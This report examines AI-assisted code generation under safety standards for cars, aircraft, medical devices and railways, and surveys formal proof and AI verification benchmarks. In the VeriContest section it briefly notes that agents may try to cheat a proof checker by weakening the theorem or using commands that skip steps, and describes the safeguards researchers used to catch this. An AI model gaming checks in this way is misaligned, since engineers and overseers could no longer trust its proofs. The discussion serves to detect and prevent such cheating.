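Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* recommends having an AI model explain warnings and suggest fixes, while an analyser without AI rechecks every change. This is sensible because the analyser can be qualified even if the model can't. But Qt, which sells the analyser, overstates the rule when it claims that every tool involved in safety-relevant verification must be fully qualified. NVIDIA's process, for example, requires qualification only at TCL2 and TCL3.

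The TCL1 route is weakest in assuming that people will catch the errors, because agents can write code faster than people can review it. If a team speeds up its agents without adding reviewers, its assistant could move from TCL1 to TCL2 even though the tool hasn't changed.

These rules will probably stay in force for some time. The training company Omnex expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026). The part on software tools was still a working draft in March 2026, according to a notice from DPS, Albania's standards body. Omnex wants the committees to close gaps on AI, but these gaps concern machine learning in the car, such as the quality of training data, rather than AI that writes code.

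### MISRA's rules and AI-written code

ISO 26262 highly recommends at every ASIL that programmers use a restricted subset of their language. For C, the usual choice is the MISRA C guidelines. According to MISRA, the consortium behind them, they began in the car industry in 1998 and have since spread to rail, aerospace, military and medical work. They ban or restrict features whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined or that programmers easily misread. *MISRA C 2025*, SciTools' list of the rules that one analysis tool supports, includes a required rule that a project "shall not contain unreachable code" and an advisory rule against unused type declarations. A team can depart from a required rule if it documents why, but it cannot depart from a mandatory rule.

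MISRA C++ does the same for C++. Its current edition dates from 2023, and a 2026 correction added no new guidelines, according to Qt's *MISRA C++:2023 (TC1:2026) Supported From Day One*.

Under MISRA C:2025, teams should treat AI-generated code like handwritten code and are advised against using the relaxed rule categories meant for automatically generated code, according to Electronic Specifier's *Parasoft supports MISRA C:2025 for safety-critical software*. The article relays a statement from Parasoft, a toolmaker whose staff sit on the MISRA working groups. Qt, another toolmaker, describes MISRA's position the same way in *MISRA in 2026* (2026), a webinar announcement.

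The relaxed categories exist for generators that translate a drawn model into C. Jill Britton of the toolmaker Perforce told Flaherty, in *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, that, for example, a rule against names that confuse the letter l with the digit 1 is pointless if no human ever reads or edits the code. People must read an agent's code, so the rule still matters for that code. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, adds that language models lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators.

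MISRA's introduction to its code generation guidelines, MISRA (2025), explains that engineers can run a model in simulation, and that under ISO 26262 they are expected to run the same test cases on the model and the generated code and compare the results. Engineers can't run an English prompt, so a team using an agent has nothing to compare the code with unless the team first writes a precise specification.

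Telling an agent to "follow MISRA" is also not enough. MISRA C:2025 made its old single-exit rule for functions optional, as Rozenau explains, but ISO 26262 still highly recommends one entry and one exit at every ASIL. An agent could therefore follow the newer MISRA rules and break the project's own. Code can also follow every MISRA C rule and still be incorrect, for example by making a car brake for a shadow.

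### What car companies say they do with AI assistants

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026), from the car parts supplier AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, is the most detailed account from 2026. It describes an assistant for C and C++ that nine AUMOVIO developers tried for two weeks on their own production tasks. They used it through Cline, an AI plugin for their IDE. AUMOVIO requires a review, a link to a requirement and a check against coding standards before anyone can commit a change.

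The assistant has tools for generating functions, editing code and verifying code against rules chosen with AUMOVIO's engineers. For each function, the model receives the full text of the linked requirements and any diagram of the intended behaviour. One example function, marked ASIL D, checks whether engine speed is between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute.

Developers can run the verify tool on any code without waiting for the agent to decide that a check is worthwhile. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote the code is a poor judge of whether that code needs checking. They call verify the most-used tool, but it got four votes and the other two tools got three each. Some developers also ran it on code people had written.

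Four of the nine respondents used the assistant daily and four rarely. One said the generated code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The pilot didn't record whether any generated code ended up in a product or how much people had edited it, so it can't show that the assistant saved time overall. The researchers also warn that their checker's scores can improve without the code becoming safer, and they want qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produces.

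Honda's research arm reports a much larger gain. DeveloperZine's *自動車は究極のフィジカルAI*, an account of a 2026 conference talk, says AI cut the effort on a 190-person-day job by a factor of up to seven. It also stresses that speed alone has no value in vehicle software that must be very safe, and that people must decide what they will evaluate and take responsibility for. The figure is a best case from one job, so it can't show what to expect on a brake controller.

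The European project AI4SDV aims to use AI to make vehicle software development much more efficient, and Fraunhofer IESE is contributing the safety engineering (idw, *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles*, 2026).

### Medical devices

IEC 62304, the main standard for medical device software, leaves far more to the manufacturer. As amended in 2015, it has three classes, and software counts as class C until the manufacturer shows that a lower class is justified:

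| Class | Worst harm the software could contribute to | Main requirements for the code |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or only an acceptable risk | Written requirements and tests of the whole system |
| B | Injury that isn't serious | Also an architecture, checks of each unit, and integration tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also a detailed design for each unit, and stricter criteria for accepting it |

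For class C, those criteria include fault handling, memory overflows, initial values and behaviour at the limits of the permitted range. The manufacturer chooses how to check them. IEC 62304 sets no coverage figure, doesn't require proof and has no general rule that the reviewer must be someone other than the programmer. A manufacturer could therefore meet its wording while reviewing an agent's code much less rigorously than an aircraft maker would have to.

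Safeguards outside the software can lower its safety class. If a separate mechanical valve keeps an infusion pump from delivering a dangerous dose, the dosing software may no longer need to be class C.

For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also control the versions of any tool that could affect the software, which would include the agent's model and settings. Ready-made libraries count as "software of unknown provenance", so if an agent imports one into a class B or C program, the manufacturer must check the library's list of known faults and write down what the library must do.

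The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts IEC 62304 but also has its own expectations. In its 2023 guidance on submissions, the FDA asks for "enhanced" documentation, including the detailed design and the results of unit and integration tests, if a software fault could probably lead to death or serious injury. It judges this risk before counting any safeguards, so the pump with the mechanical valve would still need the enhanced documentation.

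In September 2025 the FDA finalised guidance on software that medical device manufacturers use in production and quality systems. Under the guidance, a company should define what it will use the software for, judge whether a failure could endanger patients, test the software according to that risk and keep a record. An agent that writes scripts for a factory's test equipment could come under this guidance. It doesn't cover the dosing code inside a pump, which has to pass the usual design checks whoever wrote it.

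New FDA quality rules took effect in February 2026. They incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard that requires companies to validate the software they use in their quality systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes. The effort put into validation should match the risk. If a company uses an AI agent in its quality system, a new model version could count as such a change. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices concerns models that run in the device.

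### Industrial plant and railways

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted, recommends formal methods more strongly than ISO 26262 does. It recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why and should agree the reasons with its assessor. The railway standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, highly recommends formal methods from SIL 3.

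The railways' preference for proof makes practical sense because engineers can state the rules of a signalling system exactly, for instance that two trains must never have permission to enter the same section of track. "Brake when a crash is likely" is much harder to turn into a specification. But proof isn't compulsory on the railways. EN 50128 listed approved combinations of methods for SIL 3 and 4, and a team could choose static analysis instead.

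Both standards sort tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as plain text editors, produce nothing that can affect the running program. T2 tools, such as test programs and static analysers, can miss an error but not create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program. A coding agent belongs in T3, and an editor that inserts AI suggestions arguably does too. Switching on AI completion may move an editor from the class with the fewest requirements to the one with the most. A team using a T3 tool needs evidence that it meets its specification or, failing that, other measures to control its errors. With an agent, that again means checking all its output.

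IEC 61508 also advises against "artificial intelligence" for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards. This refers to AI that corrects faults while the plant is running, not AI that helps write the code.

### The sectors compared

The table compares the strictest level in each sector. None of the five standards requires proof, and none rules out AI-written code that people check in full. They differ most in review. The aviation standard requires an independent check of the code itself, while IEC 62304 lets the manufacturer choose the reviewer.

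| Standard and level | Who must review | Expected coverage | Proof | How a team may trust a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: DO-178C, Level A | Someone other than the developer | Statements, decisions and MC/DC, required | Optional | Qualify it, or verify its output |
| Cars: ISO 26262, ASIL D | Inspection highly recommended; assessor from another department | Branches and MC/DC, highly recommended | Recommended | TCL1 to TCL3, depending on later checks |
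| Medical devices: IEC 62304, class C | The manufacturer decides | The manufacturer decides | Optional | Control its version; validate quality-system software |
| Industry: IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Assessor from an independent organisation | Statements, branches and MC/DC, highly recommended | Highly recommended | T1 to T3, depending on what it produces |
| Railways: EN 50716, SIL 4 | A verifier who didn't write the code, and an independent assessor | Statements and branches, highly recommended | Highly recommended | T1 to T3, depending on what it produces |

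## What a formal proof of a program shows, and what it leaves open

A formal proof covers every permitted input, which testing can't do. However, it proves only the properties that engineers wrote down, and it holds only if their assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the program's operating environment are true.

### Contracts and loop invariants

A program proof usually starts with a contract for each function. Its precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and its postcondition states what must be true when it returns. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) traces the idea to work by C.A.R. Hoare in 1969.

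Binary search, for example, looks for a value, the key, in a sorted array. It checks the middle element, discards the half that can't contain the key, and repeats with the half that remains. Its precondition is that the array is sorted. Its postcondition has two parts. If the function returns a position, the key is at that position, and if it returns −1, the key is nowhere in the array. Without the second part, a function that always returned −1 would meet the contract.

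Loops need extra help from the programmer, because a loop can run any number of times and a tool can't follow each case separately. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For binary search, the invariant is that if the key is in the array, it lies between the positions `low` and `high`. The tool then has to prove three things:

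1. The invariant is true at the start, when `low` and `high` mark the two ends of the array.
2. Each pass preserves it. If the middle element is smaller than the key, the key can't be there or further left, so the program can safely move `low` to the next position on the right.
3. It gives the right answer at the end. If the loop finishes without finding the key, no positions remain between `low` and `high`, so the key is not in the array.

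To prove that the loop finishes, the tool also needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass, here the distance between `low` and `high`.

### How a tool turns code into logic

*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the proof as two steps. First, the tool works backwards from the postcondition to find what must be true earlier. Suppose the line `x = x + 1` must leave `x` at 10 or less. The tool replaces `x` in that requirement with `x + 1`, which gives `x + 1 ≤ 10`, so `x` must be at most 9 before the line runs. By repeating this up to the top of the function, the tool finds the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for the function to end correctly. Second, the tool must show that the programmer's precondition guarantees the weakest precondition.

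In the second step, the tool passes the resulting conditions to a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a condition false. The solver proves the condition if it shows that no such values exist, and gives the programmer a counterexample if it finds some. The solver may also run out of time, so a failed proof doesn't always mean the code is wrong. The programmer can then add hints or use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written by a person.

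### The midpoint bug

A famous bug in binary search shows what such a condition can catch. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes how the version he had written for Java's standard library went wrong after about nine years in use. Jon Bentley had made the same mistake in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a version that he had proved correct and tested. The mistake is in the calculation of the middle position, written here in C with a Frama-C contract:

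```c
/*@ requires 0 <= low <= high;
    ensures  low <= \result <= high; */
int midpoint(int low, int high) {
    return (low + high) / 2;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition.

A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `low` is 2,000,000,000 and `high` is 2,100,000,000, their sum is 4,100,000,000. On most computers the sum wraps around, which subtracts 2³² and leaves −194,967,296. Half of that is −97,483,648, so the search tries to read a position far before the start of the array. A Java program stops with an error, while a C program may do anything. The bug occurs only in arrays of about a billion elements or more, a size Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s.

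To rule out the overflow, a prover must show that the sum always fits:

```text
If    0 <= low <= high <= 2147483647
then  low + high <= 2147483647
```

The solver can't prove this because it is false, and the two numbers above are a counterexample. The safe version is `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives 2,050,000,000 for the same two numbers. The subtraction could overflow if `low` were negative, but the precondition rules that out. Adding half the distance to `low` can't take the result past `high`.

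An ordinary type checker accepts both versions, because both take two integers and return an integer.

Bentley's proof missed the problem because it treated the numbers as whole numbers with no upper limit. Users of a modern prover can repeat his mistake if they let it assume that arithmetic never overflows. Airbus's first proof tool, Caveat, assumed that the program had no run-time errors, according to *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017). The company's newer process uses a separate tool, Astrée, to check that assumption, as *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) explains.

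### Four methods compared

Contracts are the basis of deductive proof, one of four common methods. The methods differ in what they guarantee and in how much work they leave to people:

| Method | Example | What a successful result guarantees | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | Astrée | No run-time errors such as overflow or division by zero | Ranges for the inputs, tuning, and a decision on each alarm |
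| Deductive proof | SPARK (Ada), Frama-C (C) | Each function meets its contract | Contracts, loop invariants and occasional hints |
| Model checking | SPIN | The model can't reach a forbidden state | A model of the system and the property to check |
| Proof assistant | Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) | Whatever property the engineers stated and proved | The specification and much of the proof |

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations, such as ranges. If `low` and `high` can each be anything from 0 to 2.1 billion, their sum can reach 4.2 billion, so the tool raises an alarm. But a tool that tracked only ranges would also raise a false alarm for the safe version of the midpoint. Ranges don't record that `low` never exceeds `high`, so the tool would calculate that the result could reach 3.15 billion. A sound tool allows false alarms so that it never misses a real error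 of the kinds it covers. Souyris and colleagues report that Astrée produced almost no false alarms on the control programs for which its developers had specialised it, and that it could analyse 500,000 lines of code in a practical time.

Model checking explores every state a system can reach. For example, it could check that no sequence of button presses starts an infusion pump while its door is open. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so 30 of them allow more than a billion. The method therefore suits protocols and control logic better than large programs with many numeric variables.

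Teams can combine abstract interpretation with deductive proof. Moy and Ledinot describe how Dassault-Aviation checked a few hundred assertions about its Falcon business jet flight control software, which came in units of about 50,000 lines. The company proved about 85 percent of them by abstract interpretation and used deductive proof for the rest. SPARK has been used in aviation even longer. According to Military Embedded Systems, Lockheed Martin first used it in 1997 for control software on the C-130J military transport.

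### An operating system kernel and a compiler

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with one another. The research paper *seL4* gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the C code does what an abstract specification of the kernel requires. The first proof, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took only about two. It uncovered 144 faults in the C code, compared with 16 that had come to light through earlier testing and use. The proof also rules out whole classes of errors in the C code, including buffer overflows and null pointer dereferences, as the seL4 project points out.

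CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. It translates a program in 20 passes, and its developers proved each pass separately before combining the proofs. In *CompCert* (2018), Kästner, Barrho and colleagues put the total at 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years. Engineers who have proved something about C code need this guarantee because a compiler bug could make the compiled program behave differently from the source.

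Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much the proof helped. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, which they compiled with several compilers. If the compiled programs gave different outputs, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some that companies routinely used for safety-critical systems, produced wrong code at some point.

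Testing with Csmith exposed six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. These were caught by the assembler, the program that turns CompCert's output into machine code. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code bugs in the version under development. Yang and colleagues also found none of the optimisation bugs that they had found in every other compiler they tested. This is unusually strong evidence for proof, because outsiders were looking for bugs and found them only where the proof didn't apply or relied on a faulty description.

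CompCert is now used in safety-critical products. MTU adopted it for the controllers of emergency diesel generators at nuclear power plants, and Framatome uses it in reactor protection systems. In March 2026, the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. This was the first time that using a compiler had earned certification credit for critical avionics software under DO-178C and its companion standards.

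### Airbus and Paris Métro line 14

Since 2002, Airbus has replaced some unit tests of ordinary product code, which check one function at a time, with what it calls unit proof. Engineers write a function's low-level requirements as a contract, and a tool tries to prove that the C code meets it. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could rerun the proofs when they changed the code. Airbus still tested the combined software, including its timing and its interaction with hardware.

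*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from the first two years of the newer process. About 60 developers, each with 12 days of training, worked on three new avionics products containing 3,315 C functions. They proved 98.5 percent of the functions and tested the rest. Only 10 percent needed loop invariants, and 2.3 percent needed a person to help finish a proof. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

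These numbers suggest that proof can become routine, though this code was well suited to it. Airbus's coding rules keep C functions simple, and most needed no loop invariants. One reported problem was that some developers wrote the code before the contract, so the contract could repeat the code's mistakes.

Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, used a different approach, the B method. Engineers start with an abstract description of the software and its safety rules. They then add detail in steps and prove that each new version preserves the properties of the one before. The last version is close enough to a program for a tool to translate it into code.

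According to a 2006 account by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the B method, the line's safety-critical software was about 86,000 lines of Ada, generated from 115,000 lines of B. The tools produced about 27,800 conditions to prove. Engineers had to guide the prover through about 8 percent of these, which took seven person-months. They skipped unit tests for this code and reported no bugs in it during later testing or the first years of service. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre, 2023) describes using B for platform screen door controllers at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

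### A wrong or incomplete specification

The most serious gap is between what engineers prove about a program and what they want it to do. The seL4 project warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

For example, the midpoint contract above requires only a result between `low` and `high`, so a function that always returned `low` would satisfy it. A binary search using that function would still give the right answers, and a tool could prove that it does. But the search would advance one element at a time and could take a billion steps to search a billion elements, instead of about 30.

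Tools can find some gaps in a specification by checking that a contract covers every possible input, and a reviewer can check that it defines every output. Neither check will reveal that a requirement is missing altogether. Moy and Ledinot note that errors in systems already in service tend to come from requirements rather than code, and proof is least able to prevent errors in requirements.

### Hardware, timing and the tools themselves

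A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. For example, a proof that a pump never exceeds its maximum rate may assume that a flow sensor's readings stay within a certain range. If the sensor breaks and gives a reading outside that range, the pump may exceed its maximum rate even though the proof contains no mistake.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the kernel's proof. The hardware must work as its model predicts, and about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors must be correct. The proof also leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and it assumes that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The project's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long an operation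 takes.

Timing usually needs a separate analysis. A brake controller that calculates the right pressure half a second late is still dangerous. Airbus uses a tool called aiT to find an upper limit on how long a task can take. It analyzes the compiled program using a model of the processor, because the same C code can run at different speeds on different machines. The limit may be higher than the longest time the task could actually take, so engineers may have to leave processor capacity unused.

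Engineers also have to trust some of the tools. A proof's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must be correct for the proof to mean anything, a concept that *QED at Large* (2020) traces to security research by Rushby in 1981. Isabelle keeps this base small by passing every proof through a compact core, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle shouldn't let it accept a false proof. The seL4 project considers a mistake in its assumptions much more likely than an error in the prover.

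Compilers are often a bigger concern. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for C programs that monitor other systems. The verifier relies on Clang, an ordinary compiler, so a bug in Clang could invalidate its results. For some processors, the seL4 project avoids this problem by automatically checking that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

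Even CompCert's guarantee applies only to programs without undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, so it wouldn't protect a search that used the faulty midpoint. It also applies only when compilation succeeds. A comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post about testing CompCert, describes later cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error. This is inconvenient, but much safer than silently producing wrong code.

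### Why proof stayed rare, and what would change if it got cheaper

The first seL4 proof took more than two person-years for every thousand lines of C. Few companies could afford that for a whole product, but a kernel or compiler is small compared with the software that depends on it, and many products can share the cost.

Proofs also add work to later changes. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, wanted a version of CompCert to copy small blocks of data more efficiently. Besides writing the optimisation, they had to change the compiler's formal model of memory, extend a checking tool and prove a new pass. The work also replaced some unverified code that engineers had previously had to trust.

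Proof is easiest to justify for code that changes little over many releases. At Dassault, setting up the analysis took about one person-month, roughly as long as checking one release by hand. The company saved no time on the first release but saved about a person-month on each later one, as long as the algorithms didn't change substantially.

These limits may reflect the cost of proof rather than anything permanent, in which case teams would prove more of their code if proofs became cheaper. Airbus's experience supports this. Verification accounted for about 70 percent of its avionics development costs, and the company turned to proof partly to save money. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 percent. They expected a 50 percent productivity gain on their first two projects, though they had no definite measurements yet. AI tools that write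 invariants and proofs could lower the cost further.

Even if proofs became easier to produce, someone would still have to decide what a program should do. An engineer can write the requirement for a pump's dose limit in a line or two, but few people could write a complete specification of its touchscreen. Proving that a program has no run-time errors takes much less preparation, because the programming language already defines most of them. Easier proofs would therefore probably be used first to rule out overflows and invalid memory access, and then to verify functions with short, exact requirements.

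## How well AI writes code that can be verified: benchmarks and prototypes

The best AI models can now prove small programs correct for about a dollar each, which removes much of the cost that kept proof rare. Safety-critical code must also follow the project's coding rules, and its specification must require what people want. Models have become very good at proof and can usually fix breaches of coding rules once an analyser flags them, but they are less reliable at writing specifications.

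### Following coding rules

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave five free chatbots the same request to write C++ code for popular checksum algorithms, which detect errors in transmitted data, and to comply fully with MISRA C++. An analysis program then counted violations of the standard's 2008 edition.

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Breaches | Compiled |
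|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

DeepSeek's code had the fewest breaches but didn't compile, so the count alone is a poor guide to quality. One line of test data caused 12 of ChatGPT's 18 breaches. The most common fault was an implicit conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which accounted for 44 of the 155 breaches.

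These results are now mainly of historical interest because Umer used one request and early-2025 models, and the chatbots couldn't run the analyser. When Umer showed ChatGPT one of the warnings, it corrected the line. A coding agent can repeat that step until no warnings remain, so breaches in a first draft matter little if the project has a good analyser. Still, most developers in AUMOVIO's 2026 pilot reported that the assistant didn't always follow the rules.

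### A cruise control function

Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, built such a loop for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that runs on a company's own computers, because carmakers want to keep their data private. The process has four steps:

1. Specify. Engineers describe the function's inputs, outputs and conditions in one file and the car's required behaviour in another.
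2. Generate. The model writes the function in C++.
3. Check. The pipeline checks the code's structure, compiles it, analyses it for MISRA breaches and runs unit tests. After a failure the model tries again, but it doesn't see the details of failed unit tests, so it can't tailor the code to them.
4. Simulate. The function controls a simulated car behind a vehicle that changes speed at random.

In three runs, the model needed 16.3 attempts on average to pass the checks in step 3. Passing the unit tests took eight of those attempts, and passing the MISRA analysis took 4.3. With each of the three resulting functions, the controlled vehicle stayed about 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead and kept within the acceleration limit.

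However, the 10-metre target is questionable. Kirchner and Knoll also require a minimum distance that grows with speed, as the ISO standard for cruise control does. With a minimum gap of one second, for example, the two requirements would conflict above 36 km/h. At 108 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in a third of a second, so a function that always kept to the target could pass a test in slow traffic but be dangerous on a motorway. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical proof and tests in real cars to future work.

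*Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari et al., 2025) describes other attempts from this period, including one in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote MISRA-compliant C from English descriptions or formal contracts. It notes that a human expert usually still reviewed the results.

### FORGE

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add formal proof to the loop in a system called FORGE. Engineers write numbered requirements, and Claude Opus 4.8 turns them into Java in stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic. Claude may use only a restricted form of Java, so that a program can extract a state machine from the code. The state machine lists the controller's modes and the events that move the controller between them.

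FORGE then generates input for three verifiers. Dafny checks each transition against a contract. FDR4 checks that the controller can't get stuck or cycle forever without responding to anything outside. Isabelle checks that every mode has a valid next step and that certain properties always hold. A separate audit rejects proofs that succeed only because there was nothing to prove. FORGE turns each failure into an instruction, such as adding a missing transition, and Claude edits the code, so developers never have to read the formal models.

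| | Ground robot | Underwater vehicle's safety controller | Chemical detector robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| First drafts that passed everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs that passed with feedback | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounds needed | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

The verifiers found different faults. In one version of the chemical detector, the code for the final mode was empty. Dafny and FDR4 accepted the code, but Isabelle's proof failed because the mode had no next step. When Wei and colleagues showed Claude only the compilation and extraction errors, without the verifiers' results, all 15 runs ended with code that failed at least one verifier.

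All 30 first drafts failed, but they were better than that suggests. All ten drafts for the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot used a name that clashed with the reserved word "clock", which is much less serious than unsafe behaviour.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, for certification, someone would still have to show that the extracted models mean the same as the Java and qualify the chain of tools. A company would also need to validate the requirements and arrange independent checks. FORGE detects requirements that no code implements, but not requirements that the code implements wrongly. Because it generates the Dafny contracts from the Java itself, a wrong distance threshold in the code would probably reappear in the contract and pass. All three cases are small robot controllers from the same research tradition, so they don't show how well FORGE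 would work on a large program.

### Proving code against a given specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Lean. A solver handles most of the proof in Dafny and Verus, while the model has to write much more of it in Lean.

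In 2025, nine models together solved 82 percent of the Dafny tasks, 44 percent of the Verus tasks and 27 percent of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent, respectively.

Much of the difficulty with Lean came from how researchers ran the models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a rerun of 423 of the Lean tasks with GPT-5.4. In the original setup, the model solved 24.6 percent. When it could reason first, search Lean's library and build on its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3 percent within ten model calls and 95 percent within 50.

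Results on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, show the same effect. According to *Eureka* (2026), general-purpose models without Lean's feedback proved 10.6 to 19.6 percent of the tasks even with 128 attempts at each, while every agent that revised its work using the feedback proved at least 84.7 percent.

VeriContest is a benchmark of Rust programs for competition problems. When it came out in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved only 14 percent of the programs on its first attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,007. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and let agents revise each proof until Lean accepted it. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. In a second run, a cheaper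 model tried every theorem first and Opus attempted only those it failed to prove, which cut the recorded cost to $643.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. Its loop repeatedly removes the last digit of one number and appends it to another. Claude found the loop invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof: at every step, continuing from the current pair of numbers must lead to the right answer. The proof took Claude about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

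An agent can also try to cheat by weakening the theorem or using a command that makes the checker skip a step. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accepted a proof only if the theorem was exactly unchanged and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Their company, Asymptotic, verifies customers' code with the same tool, but this commercial interest matters less than usual because anyone can recheck a Lean proof.

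The VeriContest programs are short, and experts had already proved that each one met its specification. Newer theorems are harder. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that settled all 189 VERINA tasks by proving or refuting them. The researchers then had AI agents write new Rust programs and specifications, and the system proved only 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84 percent of statements about edge cases but 31 percent of explicit contracts. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI model wrote them, and a longer time limit would probably have helped.

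Whole projects are harder too. *Vero* (2026) tested agents on 43 projects that each required writing several connected modules and proving the code correct. The best agent fully solved 27, and ten were not solved by any agent. The benchmark has no concurrent protocols, in which several processes run at once, although many control systems depend on them.

The ability to write long formal proofs is no longer the obvious barrier. In November 2026, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis states, and there is no such agreement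 on what to prove about a new infusion pump.

### Writing the specification

Sorting a list shows how easily a specification can miss what people meant. An obvious requirement is that the output must be in order, but a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The table shows what happens as the requirement gets stricter, using the input [3, 1, 3], for which the right answer is [1, 3, 3].

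| Requirement for the output | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same set of values as the input | [1, 3] |
| In order, same length and same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] |

Only the last requirement forces the program to sort. A program could be proved to meet any of the others and still lose or change data. Weak specifications also occur in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results, judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak, and found that models gave trivial solutions to weak specifications.

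Even the last requirement doesn't limit how long sorting may take. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system wrote verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python, only six passed the original tests; 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Python is slow, which probably explains some of the timeouts. But a brake controller also has deadlines, and a specification that covers only its outputs doesn't require it to meet them.

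Few benchmarks measure how well models write specifications. Of the eight that *P³* (2026) compares, only VERINA and CLEVER (a set of 161 Lean problems) include that task. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses both and three others, but supplies the theorem in every case.

VeriContest tests specifications by checking that they accept correct results and reject deliberately altered ones. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt for 48 percent of the problems, compared with 92 percent for code. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5, and an agent that could test and revise its specification might do much better.

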